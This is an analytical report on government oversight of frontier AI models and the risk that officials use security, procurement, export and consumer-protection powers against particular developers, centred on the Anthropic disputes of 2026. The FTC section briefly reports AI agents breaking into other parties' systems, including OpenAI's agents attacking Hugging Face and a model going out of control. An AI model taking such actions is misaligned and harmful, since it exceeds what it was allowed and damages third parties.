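# Government oversight of frontier AI and the concern that it could be used against particular companies

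## The government bodies that oversee frontier AI, and the concern about selective use

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. Governments oversee them by testing them and, occasionally, restricting them. In the United States and Britain, AI safety institutes and security agencies share this work. The institutes are civilian offices that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, usually without any power to regulate. The security agencies are the intelligence, defence and cyber-security bodies, including the White House Office of the National Cyber Director.

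The American institute is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Critics worry that officials could use this oversight against particular companies. A government that can hold back a model or drop a supplier for security reasons can cite the same reasons to do so to a company it dislikes. The worry was fairly abstract until 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk. This designation lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts. The same year, the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

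### What an AI safety institute does and cannot do

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. In pre-release testing, a developer lets CAISI try a model before the public can use it, and CAISI reports what it finds. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a 5 May 2026 release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the standards laboratory that houses CAISI), announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had held agreements since 2024 and renegotiated them, so all five major American developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By the time of NIST's announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that only the companies and the government had used.

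Developers often give testers a version of the model with its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, reduced or removed. Testers need this version to measure how much the model could help an attacker who got around its refusals, because tests with the safeguards on measure how well it refuses.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set the institute's priorities in June 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In practice, that means testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws or help someone make or obtain a pathogen or a chemical agent. The institute also examines foreign AI systems for backdoors (hidden ways into a system), helps industry write voluntary standards, and represents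 American interests against what the department regards as burdensome foreign regulation, which makes it an advocate for the firms it tests.

Findings go to the developer, which can fix a problem before release, and to the rest of the government. In the United States, they reach other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The British institute's findings have been more visible to the public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. That comparison may understate CAISI's work, since an institute can report findings privately.

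An institute cannot license a model, fine a developer or ban a release. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published by the Associated Press in November 2026, contrasts CAISI, which only tests, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes vehicles, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. Transformer reported that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. NIST describes companies as partnering with CAISI "on a voluntary basis", so a developer could stop. UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers.

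A small budget further limits the American body. The Associated Press put the body's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's estimate for 2026 was higher, at about $15 million, mainly because it included a federal loan. By Transformer's count, the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

CAISI has little power to punish a company by itself. It matters to the concern about selective use because its technical findings can give other officials a reason to act or take one away, though those officials can also act without them. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline in 2026, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, and reported that the decision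 resulted from a contest among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders who had influence with the president.

### Origins, and the two American renamings

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order. In February 2024, the administration named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped draft that order, as its first director (Boak, 2024, *Biden administration names a director of the new AI Safety Institute*).

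National security was part of the AI Safety Institute's work from the start. In April 2024 the institute hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to design and run tests of models "that pose national security concerns", according to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024). NIST was already short of money and was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out the order. The institute also involved a broader range of groups then than it does now. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* described a consortium of more than 200 universities, unions, nonprofits and other organisations, and a new partnership with the British institute.

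President Trump revoked Biden's directives on AI in his first week back in office, but he kept the institute. Lutnick announced its first renaming on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He justified the change by saying that officials had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that innovators would no longer face such limits. FedScoop judged the body's primary role to be "more or less the same" despite the new language.

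The second renaming followed Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and the White House posted that evening as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which printed the text, described the aim as improving the technology's reputation with a public that has turned against it. According to a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order changes vocabulary but not the scope of federal law.

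CAISI became CAISSI within two weeks of the order, but the exact day is not clear. NIST last modified its topic page on AI, now headed *Super intelligence*, on 30 September. A Reuters report of 12 October, which CNA carried as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, already uses the new name.

Congress did not vote on either change. The institute has no permanent basis in statute, so the executive branch can rename, redirect or shrink it on its own authority. Its neutrality as a tester therefore depends on the restraint of whoever holds office.

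### The security agencies and what each one knows

A civilian institute knows how to measure a model, but it generally does not know which software flaws foreign intelligence services already exploit or how well the government's classified systems would withstand an attack. Other government bodies have this knowledge, and more of them began overseeing frontier AI in 2026.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects classified systems, so it is well placed to judge whether a flaw that a model finds is new or an old one that adversaries are using. *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (Expansión, 2026) cites American media reports from spring 2026 that the NSA had obtained access to Mythos and was testing it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, sees attacks on civilian agencies and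 critical infrastructure, and the Treasury knows the financial system. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave CISA and the Treasury tasks ranging from new guidance to a clearinghouse where government and industry can find and repair software vulnerabilities, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (ANSI, 2026).

The Department of Energy has its own national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, knows its own systems and how it plans to use AI in them. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, advises the president on cyber policy and took part in the first White House discussions of Mythos. UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency,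 became AISI's interim director, Transformer reported.

This expertise comes with less openness. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick gave CAISI the lead on "unclassified evaluations", but the May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators there can test a model against real secrets and intelligence, which makes the test better. But a company that cannot release a model because of a classified result may be unable to see that result or have someone else repeat the test.

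Security officials have also moved up in the hierarchy. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the Office of Personnel Management and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and it reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to produce recommendations on matters such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

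Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. Michael's position raises a narrower difficulty because the Pentagon's own AI office reports to him, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. He therefore helps set policy for companies that also supply his department, and one of them, Anthropic, is suing the department.

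### Selective use and its forms

Selective use means applying a power to one company or person for reasons other than the risk the power exists to address. Unequal treatment alone does not prove it, because companies and their models differ. Officials who act for an improper reason seldom announce it and are more likely to offer a pretext, a stated reason that is not the real one.

The most discussed form of selective use is retaliation, in which the government punishes a company for something it said or lawfully refused to do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was retaliation. The designation followed the company's public refusal to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. EFF calls the later export controls arbitrary but leaves open whether they were further punishment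 or a misguided security measure.

Officials can also use a power to help a competitor, even if they are not hostile to the company they target. Frontier models become outdated quickly, so a delay of a few weeks can drive customers to a rival whose model is still on sale. There is little evidence of this kind of use. Transformer lists several business leaders among the people who influenced the decision on Mythos and Fable, but does not report that any of them sought an advantage over Anthropic. A less visible risk is a leak from the institute's files. It handles unreleased models from all five of the main American competitors, and leaked information about one company's model could help another considerably.

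Pressure on an individual leaves fewer traces than an order against a company. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as head of CAISI. The Washington Post reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to the company, although he had given up his Anthropic equity to take the post. Current staff may also feel such pressure. Two former officials who described CAISI's new reporting line to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions.

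Selective use could also mean sparing a favoured company, by not testing it, softening the result or keeping the result quiet. Some critics interviewed by the Associated Press in November 2026 feared that the government might alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the industry. A year earlier, Oduro (2025) had objected in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable* that CAISI, whose mission is to be industry's primary point of contact, had drifted away from the academics and civil-society groups it once meant to work with. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of individual models. CAISI still issues general guidance, for instance on how developers should prepare for incidents during training, but this will not show outsiders that a company's model did badly in a test and went on sale anyway. Not all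 developers want a weak tester, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

These complaints come from more than one political side. Lutnick, a Republican cabinet secretary, accused earlier officials of using national security as a cover for regulation. EFF and the Brennan Center accuse his own administration of using it as a cover for punishment or secrecy. Lutnick objected to rules for a whole industry and did not name any company that had been singled out, so he shares the later critics' suspicion of pretext but not their complaint of unequal treatment. EFF has held its position since at least the 1990s, when it fought export controls on encryption software. A Democrat was president for most of that decade.

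### The case for acting against one company

Officials who act against a single company can make a serious argument that dangerous capabilities do not reach every developer at the same time. One company's model will cross a threshold first, and a government that had to wait for a second in order to act evenhandedly would be letting the danger spread. Mythos is an example. Anthropic kept the model from the public because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities, as Expansión reported, and gave access only to a small group of partners. When the developer thinks general release is too dangerous, the government's concern is not suspicious in itself.

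An order against one company can also be issued faster than a general rule, which takes months to draft, and some of the evidence may come from intelligence sources that a public explanation would expose. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY* (2026), opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation", and it sets up only a voluntary framework with developers. Without a general licensing requirement, the government has few options in an exceptional case other than an order against one firm. A quarrel with the government should not make a company immune, because any developer with a risky model would then have a reason to start one.

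EFF accepts that the real cyber-security risks of advanced AI may justify limited rules, but it disputes that Mythos stood apart. In its view, finding vulnerabilities was "hardly a new feat" for a language model, rivals were closing whatever gap there was, and models with similar offensive abilities faced nothing more than an invitation to submit to government testing 30 days before release. If rival models were similar, the security argument for treating Anthropic differently is much weaker, but if they were not, acting against one company was at least reasonable. EFF offers no measurements of its own to show the similarity. The American government could make them, but a side-by-side comparison of Mythos and its rivals is the sort of assessment CAISI has been unable to publish since June 2026.

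## Listing the powers that can be turned on one company

The United States has no general statute on frontier AI, so officials who want to act against a developer usually use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as directing wartime factories, reviewing foreign takeovers or policing misleading advertising. The table lists ten ways the government can act against a single company, with the usual rule for each. Most of these rules have exceptions.

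| Power | Who decides | Finding required | Notice and reasons | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I (compelled contracts) | President, who can delegate | The order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | The order itself, without reasons | Yes, but refusing in the meantime can be a crime |
| Emergency economic powers | President; Treasury or Commerce carries out the order | An "unusual and extraordinary threat", largely from abroad | None in advance | Yes on the limits of the power, rarely on whether an emergency exists |
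| Information technology supply rules | Commerce Secretary | A foreign adversary's technology poses an undue or unacceptable risk | Initial decision, then 30 days to reply | Yes, with deference |
| Review of foreign investment | Treasury-led committee; only the president can block a deal | Credible evidence that the foreign investor might harm national security | Unclassified evidence and a chance to reply | Procedure only, not the president's decision |
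| Security clearances | The agency that grants access | Access is not "clearly consistent" with national security | Usually written reasons and an internal appeal | Not the security judgement; some constitutional claims |
| Consumer-protection investigation | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The company may hold information about an unfair or deceptive practice | Written demand describing the conduct under investigation | Yes; the FTC must sue to enforce its demand |
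| Informal pressure | Any official | None | None | Only with proof of coercion and injury |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | The item needs control for national security or foreign policy reasons | Can be a letter to one company, without warning | Very limited; constitutional claims remain |
| Supplier exclusion | Head of the purchasing agency | A supply chain risk, such as sabotage by an adversary | Varies by statute | Varies by statute |
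| Pre-release testing | The developer, by agreement with CAISI | None | Findings go to the developer, unless classified | Nothing to review while testing is voluntary |

An official who wanted the least trouble would start with a phone call rather than consumer-protection law, under which the FTC has to ask a judge to enforce its demands.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. The president can delegate these powers, and departments other than the Pentagon have used them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

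Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes two ways the government can use Title I of the Act to compel a company. First, it can move its own order to the front of the company's queue, which agencies do regularly, including for software. Second, it can force a company to accept a contract, and can allocate goods and services on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. Administrations have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, except for medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

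In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The reports are solid because people on both sides described the threat. *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the meeting, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to accept the department's terms. A senior Pentagon official said the company would have to let the military use its tools "if they want to or not", Michigan Public (2026) reported. On 26 February Amodei confirmed the threat and refused to give way in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). No order under the Act is publicly known to have followed, and the department instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

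Whether an order would have been lawful depends on what the Pentagon demanded. Anthropic's contract barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use". If the department had asked only for the same model without those two restrictions, it could have argued that it was buying an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells nobody a version without them. This matters because the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. That exception makes the protection rather weak, because one government department can remove it for another.

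Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government in this first case. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. He compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. The FBI relied on a much vaguer statute than the Defense Production Act, so the comparison only partly helps Anthropic. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question. No court has settled whether a developer expresses its own views when it decides what a model will refuse to do.

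Amodei objected that the department was calling Anthropic a security risk and its model essential to national security at the same time. The two claims can be reconciled, because a department may reasonably fear depending on a supplier that sets its own limits. But it would then either replace the supplier or compel it, and threatening both in one meeting looks more like bargaining. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein quotes, has observed that just having the Act available is sometimes enough to get a result. Other developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

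Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using the Act in this way would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The Act depends on that support because Congress has to keep renewing it. Most of its powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, and a House bill proposed extending them for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The government was still spending money under the Act in October, but it did so under the Act's funding powers, so the spending doesn't show whether Title I is still in force.

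The same spending illustrates how officials can use the Act to favour companies. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described money going to a gas pipeline, among other projects. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidise industries they like under an ever wider idea of national defence. None of this money went to an AI developer, so the spending is evidence of how broadly the Act can be used, but not of selective use in AI.

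### Emergency powers, technology supply and foreign investment

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign person has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Orders under the Act could still hurt American AI developers, because they have foreign customers, investors and suppliers.

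Judges seldom question whether an emergency exists, but they enforce limits on how the president can respond to it. The Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, and in 2020 federal judges blocked his orders against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. TikTok benefited from an exception in the Act for informational materials, such as films and publications. A developer could claim the same exception for what its model writes, but that argument is largely untested.

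President Trump used the 1977 Act in 2019 to create a narrower power over information and communications technology. The Commerce Secretary can forbid Americans to buy or use technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. The department issued its first such ban in 2024, against the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky. The department could stop an American developer from using a Chinese component, though the developer itself is not an obvious target. The procedure is fairly generous compared with the president's emergency powers, because the department normally gives the company an initial decision and 30 days to answer before it makes a final one.

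The Defense Production Act also covers the review of foreign investment, and this part of the act does not expire with the rest, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, examines foreign takeovers of American businesses and some smaller investments in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data. The committee can ask for conditions, and the president can block a deal. Frontier developers need very large amounts of capital, and several have taken it from foreign funds, so a slow review could cause one of them to lose a funding round.

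No court can review the president's decision to block a deal. But an appeals court ruled in 2014, in *Ralls v. CFIUS*, that a company must be shown the unclassified evidence against it and given a chance to respond. This helps a company correct an error but does little for one that suspects a pretext. The U.S. Steel case shows how much discretion the statute gives the president. President Biden blocked the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan in January 2025 on security grounds. President Trump allowed it that June, after the companies agreed to give the government a "golden share" with a veto over certain decisions. The buyer was the same, and the evidence can hardly have changed much in five months. The two presidents may have judged the risk differently, or the new conditions may have reduced it, but a company could not have predicted either outcome from the text of the law.

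### Security clearances

A developer needs cleared staff, and usually a clearance for its premises, to work on classified government systems and to see the results of classified tests of its own models. An agency that suspended those clearances could therefore take away the company's contracts and its access to those results at the same time.

The agency that controls classified information decides who may see it. An individual who is refused a clearance normally gets written reasons and an internal appeal, though the head of an agency can withhold these in the interest of national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that an outside board could not review the security judgement behind a refusal. Courts have since read *Egan* broadly, though some will still hear a claim that the government violated the Constitution.

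Officials have already used this power against a technology company because of one employee. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who as head of CISA had rejected claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The same memorandum suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the cyber-security firm where Krebs then worked, until the government had reviewed them. Krebs left the firm within days. The White House accused him of having abused his office to censor speech. It made no comparable accusation against his colleagues, so the suspension of their clearances is hard to explain as a judgement about them.

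Trump also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at several law firms with ties to his opponents. Four of the firms sued, and all four won in district court in 2025. The government appealed. So a company has some chance in court when the president states his grievance in writing. It would have much less chance if an agency quietly suspended its clearances and said only that it was reviewing them.

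### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC investigates unfair and deceptive business practices. This civilian power has no security purpose, but it is broad enough that a developer that advertises its models as safe could face a deception inquiry after almost any serious incident.

On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation into the dangers AI poses to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The official named Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that had helped both companies analyse their safety incidents. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of about 50 pages each for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic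 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). By 4 November it had taken no legal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

Under section 6(b) of its founding statute, the FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study that has no specific law-enforcement purpose, as National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* explains. On 28 October 2026 it used this power to question nine airlines, retailers and delivery or ride-share platforms about personalised prices. In 2024 it sent orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI for a study of AI partnerships, according to O'Brien (2024), *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*. For the current AI investigation it has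 chosen civil investigative demands, which it uses to look for violations. An agency can send these to a whole industry, but they put the recipients under more suspicion than a study does.

An agency can show that an inquiry is general by choosing its recipients with a rule that an outsider could apply, such as including every developer whose agents broke into someone else's system. That rule would cover Anthropic and OpenAI. It would also cover Meta, whose models have hacked real systems too, according to Gold in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. The FTC has not confirmed sending Meta a demand, but it has said that more organisations will receive them.

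The agency should also treat similar companies alike once it has chosen which ones to investigate. Anthropic and OpenAI received document demands of similar length on the same subjects, which counts against the idea that Anthropic was the target from the start. It is less clear whether the agency has sought testimony from both companies. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but would not identify them. If OpenAI's executives were not among them, the agency will need to explain why. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the official told Reuters that this attack had made the investigation more urgent.

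Curi thought that the focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's own warning about disproportionate scrutiny. That seems premature while the other recipients are unknown. The warning comes from Anthropic's filing to sell shares, which mentions possible "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It is weak evidence because companies have a strong legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in such filings. The agency demanded testimony on the day the filing became public, but the timing would matter only if the agency had known about the filing's release and had no other reason to choose that date.

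The origin of the investigation has had too little attention. Reuters' source said that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the attack on Hugging Face. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also dates the investigation to before OpenAI's model went out of control, so the attack cannot explain why it began. Knowing what the earlier concerns were, and which companies they involved, would help to show whether the agency set out to investigate a problem or a particular company. Ferguson also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, so he investigates developers while advising on the policy that governs them.

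Companies can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, and if they still refuse to comply, the agency has to sue to enforce it. A company that suspects retaliation can sometimes go to court first. In August 2025 a district judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised Elon Musk's platform X, because she found the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The ruling was preliminary, and the FTC appealed.

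### Informal pressure

Officials can often get what they want without using any legal power. Around the time of the export-control order on Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to partners that the government had approved, Gold reported. Such a request has no standard form, and the company has no right to be told the reasons for it. A company that knows officials could use the other powers in the table may feel it has to comply.

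The Supreme Court set the main limit in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers and banks to drop it as a customer after a school shooting in 2018. It also alleged that she had met with an insurer and offered to overlook its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that, if these facts were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten others to punish or suppress the group's views. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, how the listener understood the official, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

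A month later the Court made such cases harder to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts on subjects such as COVID-19. The Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. They had not shown that a particular official's pressure caused a particular platform to restrict their posts. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating content and had started doing so before much of the pressure. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order covering officials' future conduct, they also had to show that the harm was likely to recur. The Court did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully.

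A developer that was threatened directly would be better placed to sue than the users in *Murthy*, because it would know who had said what. But if the official never carried out the threat, it would still be hard to challenge. Administrative procedure law generally allows challenges only to final decisions, and a threat is not one. If the company resists and nothing happens, it may struggle to show an injury. If it gives in, the official can say the change was voluntary, and the company may have commercial reasons that make this plausible. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, the public record might have shown only an amended contract.

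A company can also win a ruling and still collect no damages. After the Supreme Court's ruling, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A developer may also decide not to sue, since it will need the same officials when it releases its next model.

Advance government approval of models would increase this pressure. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that an administration that can hold up a developer's revenue can extract concessions. It might begin by asking for protection against cyber-attacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He cites China, where a registration requirement for algorithms became an approval system that covers models' output. The analogy is limited because Chinese companies cannot sue their government as American ones can. But for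 the reasons above, American companies may also have little success in court if they appear to have offered the concession.

### How a security reason widens discretion

When an agency makes an ordinary rule about a product, it publishes a proposal, takes comments, explains its decision and defends it in court on the evidence it had when it decided. Each of these checks is weaker when the agency acts on security grounds.

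Officials can cite urgency to avoid some of the ordinary steps set out in the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets an agency skip advance notice for good cause. The Act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions from its rulemaking requirements, whether or not the matter is urgent. Congress went further with export controls and exempted them from the Act's provisions on court review as well. Some statutes let the president waive requirements himself. In October 2026, Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) described one such waiver, which was made for oil production and refining on the ground that they were essential to national defence.

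If the company sues, the government may be able to show the judge classified evidence that the company's lawyers cannot see. The emergency powers statute expressly allows this. If that evidence were a test of the company's model, the lawyers would not know what the test involved, so they could not point out that the testers used an old version or that a competitor's model did just as well.

The judge then has to decide how much to trust the government. Courts usually defer to the executive's predictions about security, partly because officials have expertise and access to intelligence that judges lack. This is reasonable in a single case, but here the judge is deferring to a decision that nobody outside the government has been able to question. The record can also look almost the same whether the official had a genuine concern or a grudge. Even if the company wins, its model may be outdated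 by then.

The case for accepting this begins with the capabilities of frontier models such as Mythos, which found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. If the government had to publish its evidence about such a model before acting, it would give attackers a list of unrepaired flaws. A notice period could also give a careless developer time to release the model, and nobody can recall a model once its files are on the internet. Detailed rules would be written for older models, and some defenders of the administration told Gold that flexibility was preferable to a regulatory system that might soon be obsolete. They can add that the president, unlike a judge, will have to answer to voters if he fails to stop an attack.

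This is a strong argument for letting officials act quickly and keep some evidence secret, but a weaker one for letting them avoid giving reasons later. Judges already read classified evidence in surveillance and criminal cases, and a restriction can expire unless the government justifies it within a few weeks. Some security cases don't need secret evidence. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, without relying on the classified evidence the government had offered. The law named TikTok and its owner, so the government could defend a measure against one company on public evidence.

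The argument for discretion does not fit the February threat against Anthropic well. The Pentagon had set the deadline itself. The dispute was about contract terms, which the department could discuss without revealing intelligence, and Amodei had offered to keep the models available while the department moved to another supplier. The department had a serious interest in preventing a supplier from deciding which lawful missions it could carry out, but it could have made that case openly and bought from someone else.

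Critics of discretion also face a problem, because removing formal powers would not remove officials' influence. Loesel would rely on CAISI's voluntary testing. But if the government had no lawful way to stop a dangerous release, officials would have a strong reason to pressure the company in private, and courts would find that pressure harder to review than a written order.

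## Deciding where the testing body sits and who can dismiss its head

Developers submit their models to CAISI voluntarily, and they would probably stop if they thought officials were using the results against them. Their confidence that this won't happen depends partly on which part of the government the center belongs to and on who can dismiss its head.

### Four places to put it

The United States has so far kept most testing in a civilian department, the Department of Commerce. According to The Next Web, Commerce officials defended this in spring 2026 by arguing that companies would stop cooperating if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would regard such testing as a weapon. A civilian institute can also share its findings more easily with the public and outside researchers. But it depends on other agencies for intelligence about threats, and they may not want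 to share it. Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning people about a profitable product. Its secretary also oversees export controls, so he could press the institute for a finding that justified an order he already wanted to give.

A security agency has cleared staff, classified facilities and knowledge of what foreign attackers can already do. Its drawbacks are that it works in secret and may have its own uses for the models it tests. An intelligence agency might want to exploit the software flaws a model finds, while the developer would want to repair them. The Pentagon buys AI models, so it could use a poor test result to bargain over a contract.

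Two people familiar with talks in the House Science Committee told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to the Pentagon, the State Department or the Department of Energy. Energy looks the most suitable of these. Its laboratories employ many scientists with security clearances, and it has no public quarrel with a developer, but it may not want to offend the AI companies with which it has a supercomputing agreement.

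A White House office would have the influence that CAISI lacked when the administration acted against Mythos and Fable. It would also be the easiest to misuse, because the testers would work alongside the people who handle the president's political disputes. Outsiders would find it hard to check, because White House offices that only advise the president are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and presidents often refuse to let close advisers testify to Congress. The Office of the National Cyber Director is somewhat more open, since Congress created it and the Senate confirms its director.

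Congress could instead create an independent agency. Such agencies usually have several commissioners from both parties who serve fixed terms, so a new president inherits some he did not choose. This design would probably earn the most public trust. Independent commissioners can still grow too close to an industry, though, and a commission that favoured one developer would be hard to correct. Intelligence agencies might also be slow to share secrets with a commission. A more basic problem is that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can dismiss the heads of most such agencies whenever he likes.

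### Two directors in four months

Placing CAISI in a civilian agency did not stop the White House from asking Collin Burns to resign after four days in the job in April 2026. A Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, said some officials thought the request came from the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer. Transformer also attributed his removal partly to hostility towards the company. The Washington Post had reported a more respectable reason, concern about his ties to Anthropic. These explanations come largely from unnamed sources.

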